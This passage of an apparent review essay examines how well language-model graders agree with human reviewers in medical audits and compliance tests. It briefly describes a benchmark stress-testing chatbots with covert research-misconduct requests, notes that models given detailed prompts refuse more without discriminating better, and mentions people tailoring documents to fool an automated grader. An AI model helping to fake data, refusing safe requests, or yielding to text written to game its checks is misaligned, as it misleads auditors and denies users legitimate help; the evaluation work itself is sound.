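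GPT-4o's kappa against the majority of the senior radiologists was similarly lower for terms (0.55) and diagnoses (0.62) than for findings (0.79). The study probably left out cases where the four readers split two against two, because the published agreement percentages are impossible with 100 reports. Those cases would have been the hardest, so these figures may slightly overstate the model's agreement.

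Verdone and colleagues also replaced each reader in turn with GPT-4o and recalculated alpha. The average change was −0.004 for findings, −0.013 for technical terms and 0.002 for diagnoses. Each reader is in only a quarter of the possible pairs, so the effect on agreement within those pairs is about four times as large. Even so, GPT-4o's agreement would be only about 0.05 below a typical reader's on technical terms and about level on findings and diagnoses. Most disagreements about terms concerned whether a change was clinically important or just stylistic, and the readers disagreed about that too.

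GPT-4o left the gap about the same in one study and widened it in the other, though by less than the kappas suggest. Neither study gives much reason to think that models narrow the gap. I give more weight to the study with eight readers as a guide to ordinary practice, because the other study's two reviewers were colleagues who wrote the criteria and are likely to agree more than most reviewers would.

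### Models that grade documentation

Newer models have done surprisingly badly on a long checklist. In *CareTransition-Audit*, Dasula, Desikan and colleagues (2026) had 11 models answer 46 questions about each of 50 hospital discharge summaries, such as whether the summary gave the reason for a medication change. One clinician supplied the reference answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed most closely with those answers, with a kappa of 0.50, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.42.

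The clinician found 79% of the required information present, so a reviewer who answered "yes" to everything would have been right about 79% of the time. Only two of the 11 models did better, with 80% and 81%. All 11 reported more gaps than the clinician did, which would waste reviewers' time but is safer than overlooking missing information.

Agreement with the clinician was again not consistently higher on factual sections than on those needing judgement. The top models agreed fairly well with the clinician on the section about diagnoses and the course of treatment, but every model had a kappa near zero on the patient's history and examination, which sounds more factual. If that section had few real gaps, their rarity could again partly explain the low kappas.

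The clinician marked 38 of the 2,300 answers "unclear" because the information was incomplete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to 20 of these and "yes" to 15, while Gemini 3 Flash answered "no" to 17 and "yes" to 20. Dasula and colleagues conclude that the models are overconfident about ambiguous notes. That is plausible, but the study had only one clinician, and a second might also have given definite answers to many of the 38.

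*Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* (Hudson, James and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. The researchers trained Llama 4, an open model from Meta, on 1,876 discharge summaries from an English hospital to predict whether clinicians had rated a section "perfect". Given one perfect and one imperfect entry, the model ranked the perfect one higher about 96% of the time for instructions to the family doctor and 95% for advice to patients, but only 67% for medication changes.

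More than 20 clinicians did the ratings, and nobody measured how well they agreed. Medication changes may have been hard for the model, or the clinicians may have applied different standards to them. The reported accuracy of 85.4% for the medication changes section doesn't show which explanation is right. Together with the reported sensitivity and specificity, it implies that about half of the test entries were perfect, compared with 90% of the entries in the full data.

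Human reviewers can disagree widely on ratings of this kind. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, senior doctors compared summaries written by a model and by physicians. Their ratings matched exactly 26% to 47% of the time, depending on which quality they were rating, and came within one step 63% to 88% of the time.

Mohajerani, Mohajerani and colleagues (2026), in *Automated quality assurance for emergency department documentation*, did measure how well human reviewers agreed with each other. Six emergency doctors and a model reviewed 17 invented charts of patients with chest pain. On whether a chart should pass, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.85 between the model and individual doctors, and from −0.12 to 0.68 between doctors. The model agreed with the doctors at least as well as they agreed with each other, but nobody had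 trained them to apply the standard in the same way. With only 17 charts, changing one decision moves the agreement rate by about six percentage points.

### Models that look for adverse events

Harm is much rarer than poor documentation, so even a model with high specificity can raise mostly false alarms. *Utilizing large language models for detecting hospital-acquired conditions* (Cheligeer, Southern and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models on 10,066 hospital patients in Calgary. Six nurses had reviewed the charts and found 40 cases of a blood clot in the lung resulting from hospital care. The models had to find the clot, work out whether it had developed after admission and decide whether care had contributed.

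The best overall performer, Google's Gemma, caught 35 of the 40 cases and correctly cleared 98.4% of the other patients. But only about one in six of its alarms was correct, and its kappa with the nurses works out at just under 0.3. A hospital could use it to reduce 10,000 charts to about 200 for nurses to read, but it would miss five cases. The model's count would be about five times too high, so the hospital could not use it as its rate of harm. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* describes a similar result for cancer treatment, where sensitivity was about 95% but only about 15% of alarms were correct.

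Agreement between human reviewers also depends on how clearly medicine defines the event. In *Extracting adverse event nature, severity, timelines and resulting interventions from clinical notes*, two reviewers checked a model's findings about patients who had received CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment made from modified immune cells. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.96 for the grade of cytokine release syndrome, a dangerous immune reaction that doctors grade on a defined scale, but 0.40 for the nature of adverse events on a more general list. The model's measured accuracy on that list therefore depended partly on which reviewer checked it.

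## Model graders of rule-following checked against human panels

Several studies in the last section compared a model with only one or two people, so when they disagreed, it was hard to tell whether the model was wrong. Researchers who test AI systems also use models to grade whether a text follows written rules, and some have had several people grade the same items. The items are mostly chatbot responses and short invented documents, but the task resembles an audit.

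### Three annotators and two graders on research misconduct

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether chatbots refuse to help with research misconduct, such as inventing data. It used 270 scenarios, each worded in five ways. Four wordings ask for help with misconduct, ranging from overt to covert, and the fifth asks for something legitimate. Sixteen models produced 21,600 responses, and two graders, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, classified each response as complying with the request or refusing it.

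Three people independently labelled 1,000 sampled responses using the same rubric, and 997 received valid labels. Pairs of annotators agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of responses (kappa 0.852 to 0.894). GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority on 90.8% (kappa 0.857) and Claude on 91.5% (kappa 0.868). The two model graders agreed with each other on 96.3% of a much larger set (kappa 0.942).

These kappas are flattering. With two possible findings, 90.8% agreement cannot produce a kappa above about 0.82. The published figure seems to count four findings, because responses to legitimate requests had their own two labels, "helpful compliance" and "false refusal". The graders had a separate prompt for legitimate requests, so they could not mix up the two sets of labels, yet the calculation rewards them for keeping the sets apart. For the misconduct requests alone, the published percentages imply kappas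 of roughly 0.77 for GPT-5.5 and 0.79 for Claude, compared with 0.81 between annotators and 0.91 between the graders. (This assumes that about half the responses were refusals, as in the full data.)

The next table shows agreement by wording. The figures for two annotators are calculated from how often all three agreed.

| Wording of the request | Two annotators | GPT-5.5 and the majority | Claude and the majority | The two graders |
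|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 86% | 87.5% | 88.2% | 96.3% |
| Overt | 95% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| Covert | 85% | 77.7% | 76.6% | 92.4% |
| Most covert | 96% | 96.5% | 97.4% | 96.7% |
| Legitimate | 99% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 99.0% |

The graders did about as well as a second annotator except on covert requests, where they did worse. What the user asks for probably explains this better than disguise alone, which can't account for the high agreement on the most covert requests. In one scenario, a researcher's experiment stopped early. In the covert version, the user asks how to write up the result so that the unfinished run doesn't weaken the story. A response can mix honest advice with advice that hides the problem, and people may disagree about which there is more of. In the most covert version, the user asks for the final row of the results table, including numbers nobody measured,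 so a reviewer only has to check whether the response supplies them.

Agreement was also low on the most overt requests, in which users often ask whether a plan is acceptable. In the overt requests, they ask the chatbot to carry out the plan. Agreement was therefore lower on the two wordings used to seek advice than on the two used to request finished work.

The rubric is also unclear about mixed responses. It defines a refusal as a response that gives no useful guidance for misconduct, but it has a "complicit refusal" category for responses that resist but still give such guidance. A careful grader could put such a response in either category.

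On covert requests, the graders agreed with each other far more often than with people. If the rates in the table cover the same responses, both graders contradicted the human majority on about 19% of these requests. The figure would have been about 5% if their disagreements with people had been independent. A second model's agreement would therefore have been little reassurance on the hardest requests.

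Agreement depended more on the annotator than on the grader. Kappa between a grader and a single annotator ranged from 0.80 to 0.92, while the two graders' kappas with the majority differed by 0.01. Claude returned no usable finding for 979 of the 21,600 responses, compared with 108 for GPT-5.5. In the sample that people checked, 13 of Claude's 24 missing findings were on covert requests, so its agreement figure leaves out some of the hardest cases. An audit would have to send responses without a usable finding to a person.

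### Legal experts and the EU's AI Act

People agreed less when the rule was a real law. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could assess compliance with the European Union's AI Act. The Act sets requirements, including record keeping and human oversight, for high-risk AI systems such as those that score people's credit. An OpenAI model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems, with instructions that steered two thirds of them towards breaching a particular article of the Act.

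Six law students, law graduates and lawyers took part, and three of them rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict annotator and one unusually lenient one, and removing both raised alpha to 0.786. On one credit-scoring excerpt, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5.

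The study then compared ten models with the median expert rating. Weighted kappa, with quadratic weights, ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts. (Newer models have since replaced all ten.)

Gemini's advantage over the experts was smaller than the gap between 0.863 and 0.651 suggests, because the median of three ratings is steadier than one person's rating and therefore easier to agree with. If alpha behaves like an intraclass correlation and the median like an average, a fourth expert of the same quality would score about 0.74 against the panel. Five of the ten models scored higher than that, so the best models probably did agree with the panel more than another such expert would have.

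The invented documents may also have helped the models. A language model wrote them with a specific breach in mind, and another model may find such a breach more easily than a gap in a real company's paperwork. In early trials, simpler prompts produced violations that were far too obvious. The final excerpts were better, and experts gave them a median plausibility rating of 4 out of 5.

Some models were consistently lenient. The o3 mini model rated 54.2% of excerpts above the expert median and only 1.7% below it. It ranked the excerpts slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4, with a rank correlation of 0.80 against 0.78, but its kappa was much lower, at 0.62 against 0.77. A study that reported only correlations would have made o3 mini look like the slightly better auditor, even though it would have passed many more documents that the experts doubted.

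### A check on 36 responses

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, validated their grader on a much smaller sample. They asked chatbots for help with things that Chinese or EU rules may forbid, such as marking down job candidates because of their previous salary. A model grader checked each answer against lists of what it must and must not include. The team compared the grader's scores with a human evaluator's on 36 responses, three from each of 12 categories. Weighted kappa was 0.79, and the average error was 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the grader reliably approximates human evaluation.

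The average error is below 0.05, but the grader can't be wrong by 0.05 on a single response. Required points make up 60% of the score, so on a question with three of them, a disagreement about one changes the score by 0.2. The published error figures exactly match what nine such disagreements would produce if eight were on questions with three required points and one was on a question with four. The grader would have scored higher than the human in seven of the nine. On this reading, they gave the same score to 27 of the 36 responses, or 75%, though with so few responses the true rate could plausibly be between 59% and 86%.

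The check also has no baseline for agreement between humans, because it compared the grader's scores with only one person's. The paper doesn't make clear whether the legal expert scored the 36 responses or wrote them. The team took the first three questions in each category instead of a random three, which could skew the sample if the questions were in a meaningful order.

The rubric may be a bigger problem. When three legal experts answered a sample of the questions, their answers covered only 55% of the rubric's required points on average. The experts may have missed real problems, or the rubric may include points that a competent lawyer would not think to mention in a brief answer. Either way, a grader can apply the rubric accurately without judging compliance as a lawyer would.

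### Two assessors and 90 security controls

For a master's thesis at the University of Washington, *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Bhaladhare (2026) built a tool that audits how organisations manage the risks of their AI systems. A model reads evidence such as policies and monitoring data and scores each of 30 controls from 0 to 5. Bhaladhare tested the tool on three fictional organisations, for a total of 90 assessments. Two human assessors scored the same controls without seeing the model's scores.

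The assessors gave the same score on 65 controls (72.2%) and differed by more than one point on only two. The thesis reports that the model agreed with them on 73 controls (81.1%) and describes this as strong calibration.

However, the two percentages use different definitions of agreement. The assessors had to match each other exactly, while the model only had to come within half a point of their average. If one assessor gave a 2 and the other a 3, this counted as a disagreement between them, but the model counted as agreeing if it gave either score. Under the model's rule, each assessor would have agreed with the average on 88 of the 90 controls. Under the assessors' rule, the model would have matched a single assessor on between 67% and 77% of controls, depending on how many of its 73 matches were on controls where the assessors differed. That is about as often as the assessors matched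 each other.

The thesis is weak evidence, though. It gives two incompatible accounts of the model's scores for one organisation, a bank. In the first, the model gave a 4 on 29 of the 30 controls and a 5 on the remaining one. In the second, it gave a 1 on at least three controls. The assessors also knew the author, and they had a document listing the expected range of scores for each control, which would tend to make them agree.

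The model and the assessors disagreed on two controls at another organisation, where someone had described a practice but supplied no documents to prove it. The model gave both controls a 1, while both assessors gave them a 3 because the description was specific and plausible. The model was stricter because its instructions capped the score for undocumented claims. AdvanceMed and KePRO had disagreed in the same way over Medicare's equipment claims.

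### Graders and physicians in health care

The best-known check of a health care grader is part of HealthBench, a test of chatbots' answers to health questions that OpenAI released in 2025. A model decides whether each answer meets criteria written by physicians, and physicians judged some of the answers against the same criteria. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), which covers 49 studies, reports that agreement ranged from 0.572 to 0.706 between the model and physicians, and from 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians.

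These figures are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 score for "met" and the F1 score for "not met", so the rarer finding counts as much as the common one. Random guessing scores about 0.5 at best. The physicians therefore agreed with one another only moderately better than chance, and the model did about as well. The ranges alone don't show that the model matched physicians on every kind of question, since its lowest score may come from a topic on which physicians agreed well.

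MedHELM, another test of medical AI, had a similar result. The intraclass correlation was 0.47 between a panel of models and clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians. Because the panel's figure is slightly higher, disagreement between experts isn't quite the ceiling on a grader's performance that Li, Akhtar and colleagues describe.

Panels as large as HealthBench's 262 physicians and MedHELM's 49 clinicians are very unusual. Of the 49 studies in the review, 13 had no human validators at all. The other 36 had a median of three, and only five studies had 20 or more. Six studies did not state the validators' credentials. In the others, validators ranged from specialists with decades of experience to graduate students. With so few people, one strict or lenient reviewer can noticeably change the reference standard, as the two outlying annotators did in the AI Act study.

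Human validation does not always provide an independent comparison. In some of the studies, experts reviewed a sample of the grader's findings without grading the items on their own. Reviewers who have seen a plausible answer may accept it even if they would have reached a different one alone.

In a separate review of 134 studies, Li and colleagues are more optimistic, describing agreement between model graders and experts as often moderate to strong, though it varied widely between tasks. Graders agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 statements when checking facts in summaries of hospital stays, but on only 73% of judgements about mental health counselling. Correlations with expert scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.94.

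When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 for unaltered concepts but 0.24 for concepts that the researchers had altered. Auditors mainly need to notice when something is wrong, so good agreement on sound material may be weak evidence of how well a grader would audit.

Both reviews find higher agreement on structured tasks than on open-ended ones. Li, Akhtar and colleagues report agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. A difference in this direction is plausible, but its size is uncertain because the ranges combine different statistics. For example, the 0.47 is an intraclass correlation, and percentage agreement in the same study could have been much higher. In one study in the larger review, 80% agreement corresponded to a kappa of 0.59.

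The favourable figures also come from the small share of studies that reported a kappa or an agreement rate. Researchers have little reason to publish a grader that failed its check, so the average grader in use may be worse than the graders in those studies.

### From test items to patient charts

These studies are reasonable evidence that a good model can apply a clear rule to a short text about as consistently as a trained person. The evidence is most relevant to systems that break an audit into small questions, such as the billing grader that checks one claimed item at a time, and much less relevant to a model that has to audit a whole chart.

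Most of the texts were very short. Meguimtsop and colleagues limited nearly all the chatbots to 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words, and Zhang and colleagues asked for no more than 200 words. The graders were given everything they needed, whereas anyone auditing a sepsis case, human or model, may miss a crucial note. The thesis came closest to testing this problem, by accident, when the person running the tool failed to upload relevant evidence for seven controls and the model scored them lower than the full evidence deserved.

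The rubrics in most of these studies were also unusually convenient, because the researchers wrote the rules for the test and could explain or reword them if annotators were confused. Medicare's contractors had to use a contradictory manual. The AI Act study is the main exception among these studies because it used a real law that no court had yet interpreted. Its experts agreed with one another less than the annotators in the misconduct study did, although the five-point scale probably accounts for some of the difference.

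Violations were common by design, so these tests don't show the false-alarm problem that affected the Calgary study of blood clots. A grader that correctly classifies 90% of violations and 90% of compliant texts will be right about 90% of the texts it flags if half of all texts contain a violation, but only about 32% if 5% do. The grader's sensitivity and specificity could also change on ordinary records, because violations planted for a test may be easier or harder to spot than those that occur naturally.

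Finally, a hospital gains or loses money from an audit's findings, and it can appeal or change how its doctors write their notes. Nobody in these studies had money at stake. Marino and colleagues warn that companies could tailor their documentation to get a favourable result from a model, but none of these studies tested that. The misconduct study disguised the requests to the chatbots, but the chatbots did not write their responses to fool the graders. A doctor who knows which phrases the grader looks for could add them to every note, and the model and a human reviewer might then agree that the chart complies.

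## What changes when the prompt, the rubric or the model changes

A published agreement figure describes one model with one prompt, one rubric and one set of examples. A hospital may get a different figure if it writes its own prompt or if the vendor replaces the model. Some findings also change when the same audit is repeated with nothing altered, so a new prompt or model matters only if it changes more findings than a repeat run does.

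### Running the same grader again

Many researchers set a grader's "temperature" to zero, which makes the model choose the most probable next word each time. For models that run on a vendor's computers, this reduces random variation but doesn't remove it. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two chatbots' answers to 500 questions at this setting, three times on the same day with a fixed model version. On average, 21.2% of the results (a win for either chatbot or a tie) differed between two runs, but the changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by about one point out of 100.

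A hospital's compliance rate could appear just as steady even if many of the findings behind it changed. That may be acceptable in a monthly report, but a demand for repayment depends on the finding for a single claim.

Models answer simple questions about a patient's chart much more consistently. Goodman, Robinson and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether each of 1,017 hospital patients had recently lived in a nursing home or similar facility (*Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, 2025). Its answers on five consecutive days agreed with a kappa of 0.98.

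Most of the findings that change are borderline. When Yorke repeated a run, 43% of questions that had been ties got a different result, compared with about 5% of those with a clear winner. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that a decision model called Jev changed about 3% of its findings over five runs, all in cases where it had estimated a probability close to 50% that the answer met the rubric.

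A grader can be consistent and still be wrong. Yorke's most repeatable set-ups asked for a verdict without any reasoning, and only 2% to 7% of their results changed on a second run. But one of them produced ties on 43.5% of questions, compared with 18.5% for the standard set-up.

### Wording and order

Yorke also tested different instructions. Telling the model to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of results, 6.7 percentage points more than repeated runs would, although the overall score barely moved. Asking only for the verdict, which also removed several other instructions, changed 41.6% of results, 28.2 points more than repeated runs would.

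Rewording a prompt has some effect even when the meaning stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 models two versions of the same instructions for 880 items. After accounting for each model's disagreement with itself, the rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, but the drop was large enough to matter in practice on only two. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), replacing a structured rubric with a single sentence lowered one grader's accuracy by 4.8 to 6.5 points, while changing the temperature shifted it by at most 0.6 points. The format had a different effect for a second pairing of models.

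The effects of several changes don't simply add up. *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data* describes a test on 40 comments in which giving the model a role and some context raised kappa with human reviewers from 0.42 to 0.73. Adding step-by-step instructions to that prompt lowered kappa to 0.48. Repeated runs of these prompts differed by at most 0.09, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain these changes.

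Order matters most when a grader compares two answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that swapping the order of the two answers reversed 32% of the weakest model's verdicts and 12% to 15% for much stronger models. An auditor rarely compares two charts, but a checklist also has an order, and a model's answer to one item may affect the next. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's essay scores when it graded five criteria together and in separate requests. On one set of essays, the scores from separate requests agreed better with human scores on four criteria and worse on the fifth, though most of the differences were small.

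### Rules and worked examples

Two studies from a hospital in Leipzig show how much the information given to a model can matter. Both used reports of operations to remove meningiomas, which are usually benign tumours of the membranes around the brain. In the first, Lehmann and colleagues gave 100 reports, the German code catalogue and the hospital's list of frequently used codes to GPT-4o and to CodeMedic, a version of GPT adapted for medical coding.

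| Who or what coded the reports | Main codes correct | All codes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Professional coders | 100% | 94% |
| Surgeons | 99% | 69% |
| CodeMedic | 89% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 71% |

GPT-4o and the surgeons got about the same share of reports completely right, but their errors would have different consequences in an audit. The surgeons mostly left out the code for monitoring nerve function, an omission that costs the hospital money. The models often included a code for a skull repair when the surgeon had only put the patient's own piece of bone back, and an insurer could challenge that charge.

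In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026) varied the information they gave GPT-5, using the same 100 reports in each condition.

| Information added | Reports coded correctly | Total mistakes | Invented or misapplied codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 132 | 105 |
| The 662-page code catalogue | 44% | 78 | 51 |
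| Typical phrases and their codes, from 50 other reports | 70% | 35 | 2 |
| Written rules for the most common codes | 79% | 21 | 8 |
| All three | 86% | 14 | 6 |

The catalogue reduced mistakes but did not increase the number of correctly coded reports. It lists the codes, while the rules explain when each applies. Using all three together did seven points better than using the rules alone, but that difference could be due to chance.

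GPT-5 with the catalogue did much worse than the older GPT-4o did with the catalogue and the list of frequent codes. The second study defined correct coding more strictly, so the gap doesn't compare the models fairly, but a newer model did not make up for missing instructions. The correct answers started from the hospital's own final coding, so some of the improvement may come from learning local conventions. A hospital would also need similar rules for every other kind of operation.

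Adding worked examples to the prompt has had mixed results. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models score 122 medical students' summaries of patient cases. All four agreed best with the experts when the prompt included three scored examples with explanations, and the best model reached 77% exact agreement. Agreement was higher on items with two possible scores than on those with three, as one would expect from chance alone. But examples did not clearly help in *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, where GPT-4o's highest kappa with a human rater was 0.83 without them and 0.78 with them, a difference well within the margin of error.

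Changing the rubric or prompt can improve one model's grading and worsen another's. Huynh and colleagues added context and three examples to a rubric and asked about each criterion separately. On one set of essays, these changes raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all five criteria but lowered Llama 3.1's significantly on three of them.

It's also risky to judge a revised rubric by whether models agree with one another. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a method of clarifying rubrics without human labels. The method increased the models' agreement with one another but not with people. It used no information about which of several possible readings people intended.

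### A different model

Yang and colleagues compared eight graders on four sets of human judgements, mostly about which of two answers was better. Four of the graders were versions of the open model Qwen3, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and the other four were successive releases of MiniMax M2.

Moving from the smallest Qwen model to the next size was the only change that reliably improved accuracy, raising it from 46% to 62% on one dataset and by less on another. No MiniMax release was significantly better than the one before. On two datasets, the largest Qwen model scored slightly lower than the smallest, though the differences could be chance. No grader was best on all four datasets. Most of the models were small or mid-range, so the results do not rule out large gains from today's strongest ones, but a hospital would have to test for this on its own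 charts.

The best grader's kappa with human labels was 0.753 on one dataset, where the human figure was 0.920. On another it was 0.620 and the human figure was 0.562. Mistakes in the human labels can produce the second result, as they may have in *AlphaDiana*, and the model need be only slightly more accurate than a person. Suppose half the charts are non-compliant, one reviewer is right with probability a, another with probability b, and their errors are independent. Then

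κ = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

If two people are each right 87.5% of the time, their kappa is 0.56. A model that is right 91% of the time has a kappa of 0.62 with either person.

A model could score higher than the human figure while being less accurate than a person. The majority of three such people is right 96% of the time, and a fourth person of the same quality would have a kappa of 0.69 with that majority. A model that scored 0.62 against the majority would be right only 84% of the time. Yang and colleagues describe the comparison on the first dataset as matched, meaning that they tested the model and the annotators in the same way, but they don't say this about the second. The 0.620 is therefore weak evidence that the model was better than a person.

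Changing the model can also make an audit stricter or more lenient. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average score shifted significantly in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than its predecessor.

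### Juries and debates

If three graders are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 84% of the time. Yang and colleagues found almost none of this benefit when one model voted several times. The correlation between its errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen models on one dataset and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, so the extra votes mostly repeated the first. Five votes from the smallest Qwen model were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for one vote, but this is a poor example of the limits of voting because a majority vote shouldn't help a grader that is usually wrong. Majority votes among different models were also less accurate than they would have been with independent errors.

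Debate seemed to help more, though the gain may simply have come from a stronger model's verdict replacing a weaker one's. Two models gave verdicts and then responded to each other for up to three rounds. When the smallest Qwen model debated a much stronger one, the final verdicts were about 30 points more accurate than the first ones. The best mixed pair reached 89.7% accuracy, but its stronger model scored 90.0% on its own.

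The software also counted any unreadable first answer as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore have come from repairing unreadable answers. Pairs of equally strong models, which are a better test of debate itself, gained five points at most.

### How to calibrate a grader

Calibration improves the prompt, rubric, examples or threshold using charts that people have already labelled. Goodman and colleagues' nursing home study is a good example.

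1. **Label a development set.** Reviewers at the University of Maryland's hospitals labelled 1,020 notes. Two of them read the same 50 notes first, which gave a human baseline (kappa 0.85).
2. **Inspect the disagreements.** The model had wrongly flagged 21 patients and missed two. Six of the false alarms were people in independent housing for older adults, and three were patients whose doctors had only recommended a future placement.
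3. **Revise the rubric.** The team added descriptions of what did and did not count. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction in Behavioral Health* recommends small changes at this stage, so that their effects remain identifiable. The whole development set needs another run after each change, because a correction for one kind of chart can cause mistakes on another.
4. **Freeze the set-up.** From here on, the model version, prompt, examples and threshold stay the same.
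5. **Test it on unseen cases.** The team used 1,067 notes from Johns Hopkins, a different health system. Compared with the original prompt, the revised one reduced false alarms from about 69 to 41 and missed three patients instead of two.

The team then reread the remaining disagreements and decided that the model had been right in 35 of the 41 supposed false alarms. If so, the reviewers at Johns Hopkins had found only 46 of at least 81 patients who had lived in a care facility. Further tuning the prompt to match the reviewers' labels would have made the model miss the same patients. As in the sepsis study, rereading only the disagreements cannot reveal patients whom both the model and the reviewers missed.

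Some software can automate the revision step. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods that rewrote a grader's instructions or chose its examples, using 500 customer service messages at a time. The methods could restore accuracy after the mix of messages changed, but none worked best in every setting. The software received human scores for every message, which few hospitals could afford to provide. Some tests of such tools are also very small. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86, measured on only ten cases.

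### Testing on the cases used for tuning

Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 50 charts, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors were independent, the best prompt would score about 90% by luck. In practice, prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same charts, so the best score would be inflated by less, but it would still be too high.

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Pro to tune a grading prompt on 540 human-labelled texts. DeepSeek's agreement with the human labels, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.555 on those texts and 0.350 on 108 new ones. Kimi K3, which was not used in the tuning, scored 0.712 and 0.711 with the same prompt, so the new texts were probably no harder. The tuning had probably fitted the prompt to DeepSeek's mistakes on the first set.

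Some tuning procedures guarantee a good score on the sample used for tuning. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, for example, recommends revising the prompt until two measures of performance exceed 0.8 on a calibration sample. This is a sensible stopping rule, but the final scores are not evidence of how the grader will perform on new records.

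### When a prompt only moves the threshold

A prompt that tells the grader to fail a chart whenever it has doubts will catch more violations and raise more false alarms. Signal detection theory separates this shift from a real improvement. If H is sensitivity and F is the share of compliant charts that the grader wrongly flags, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the grader is better at telling violations from compliant charts, and a lower c means it is more likely to flag either kind.

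The table shows an imaginary grader with a d′ of 2 reviewing 1,000 charts, 50 of them non-compliant. Only c changes from row to row.

| Instruction | c | Violations caught | False alarms | Correct findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail if in any doubt | 0 | 42 of 50 | 151 | 84% |
| Fail if probably non-compliant | 0.5 | 35 of 50 | 63 | 92% |
| Fail only if clearly non-compliant | 1 | 25 of 50 | 22 | 95% |

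The last prompt has the highest accuracy but misses half the violations. A developer who chose prompts by percent agreement would pick it and might believe the grader had improved. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) notes that when two models are compared at their usual thresholds, the worse grader can have the higher sensitivity.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 24 kinds of prompt on 13 models that had to refuse harmful requests and answer safe ones. After accounting for the other factors, the priority set by the prompt explained 29% of the remaining variation in the models' bias towards refusing or answering (c), but only 8% of that in their ability to tell harmful requests from safe ones (d′). More detailed prompts made the models more willing to refuse without reliably making them better at recognising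 harmful requests. Auditing charts is a different task, but it also requires the model to choose between two responses, passing a chart or failing it.

Goodman and colleagues' revision looks similar. The published results imply that d′ was about 3.2 before the revision and 3.3 after, so most of the improvement in accuracy came from raising the threshold on a set where few patients had lived in a care facility. A higher threshold is still useful if false alarms waste reviewers' time. The rules in the Leipzig study reduced both unsupported codes and other mistakes, so they did more than move a threshold. A prompt seems most likely to improve discrimination when it supplies information the model lacked.

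### What to record and retest after an update

For every finding, a hospital should store the exact model version, the date, the full prompt with its rubric and examples, the settings, and the parts of the chart that the model received. It should also keep the model's original answer and a record of how the software turned that answer into a finding. The debate experiment lacked that record. A model name ending in "latest" is not enough, because the vendor can change which version it refers to.

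Before switching, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same human-labelled charts, and run the old one twice to measure how much its results vary between runs. Reviewers should compare missed violations and false alarms separately. The hospital needs to save the old version's results in advance because vendors withdraw models. One of the 12 models in Sunkavalli's study became unavailable before the work was finished.

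Sunkavalli estimates that rescoring 20 essays would usually have detected four of the five shifts between models, while detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. A compliance audit needs a larger set, because 20 randomly chosen charts would contain only one violation on average if 5% of charts were non-compliant. Even 50 violations give only a rough answer, since a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would mean five more missed violations.

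If the new version is stricter or more lenient, the hospital can recalibrate it and test it on fresh charts. In Sunkavalli's study, recalibration with 100 human-scored essays removed the apparent 133-point drop between the two Sonnet versions. Recalibration corrected the average but not every individual score. After similar recalibration, one of the strictest models still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark.

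A grader also needs retesting when the rules or the charts change, even if its vendor has changed nothing.

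## Systematic errors of model graders and of human reviewers

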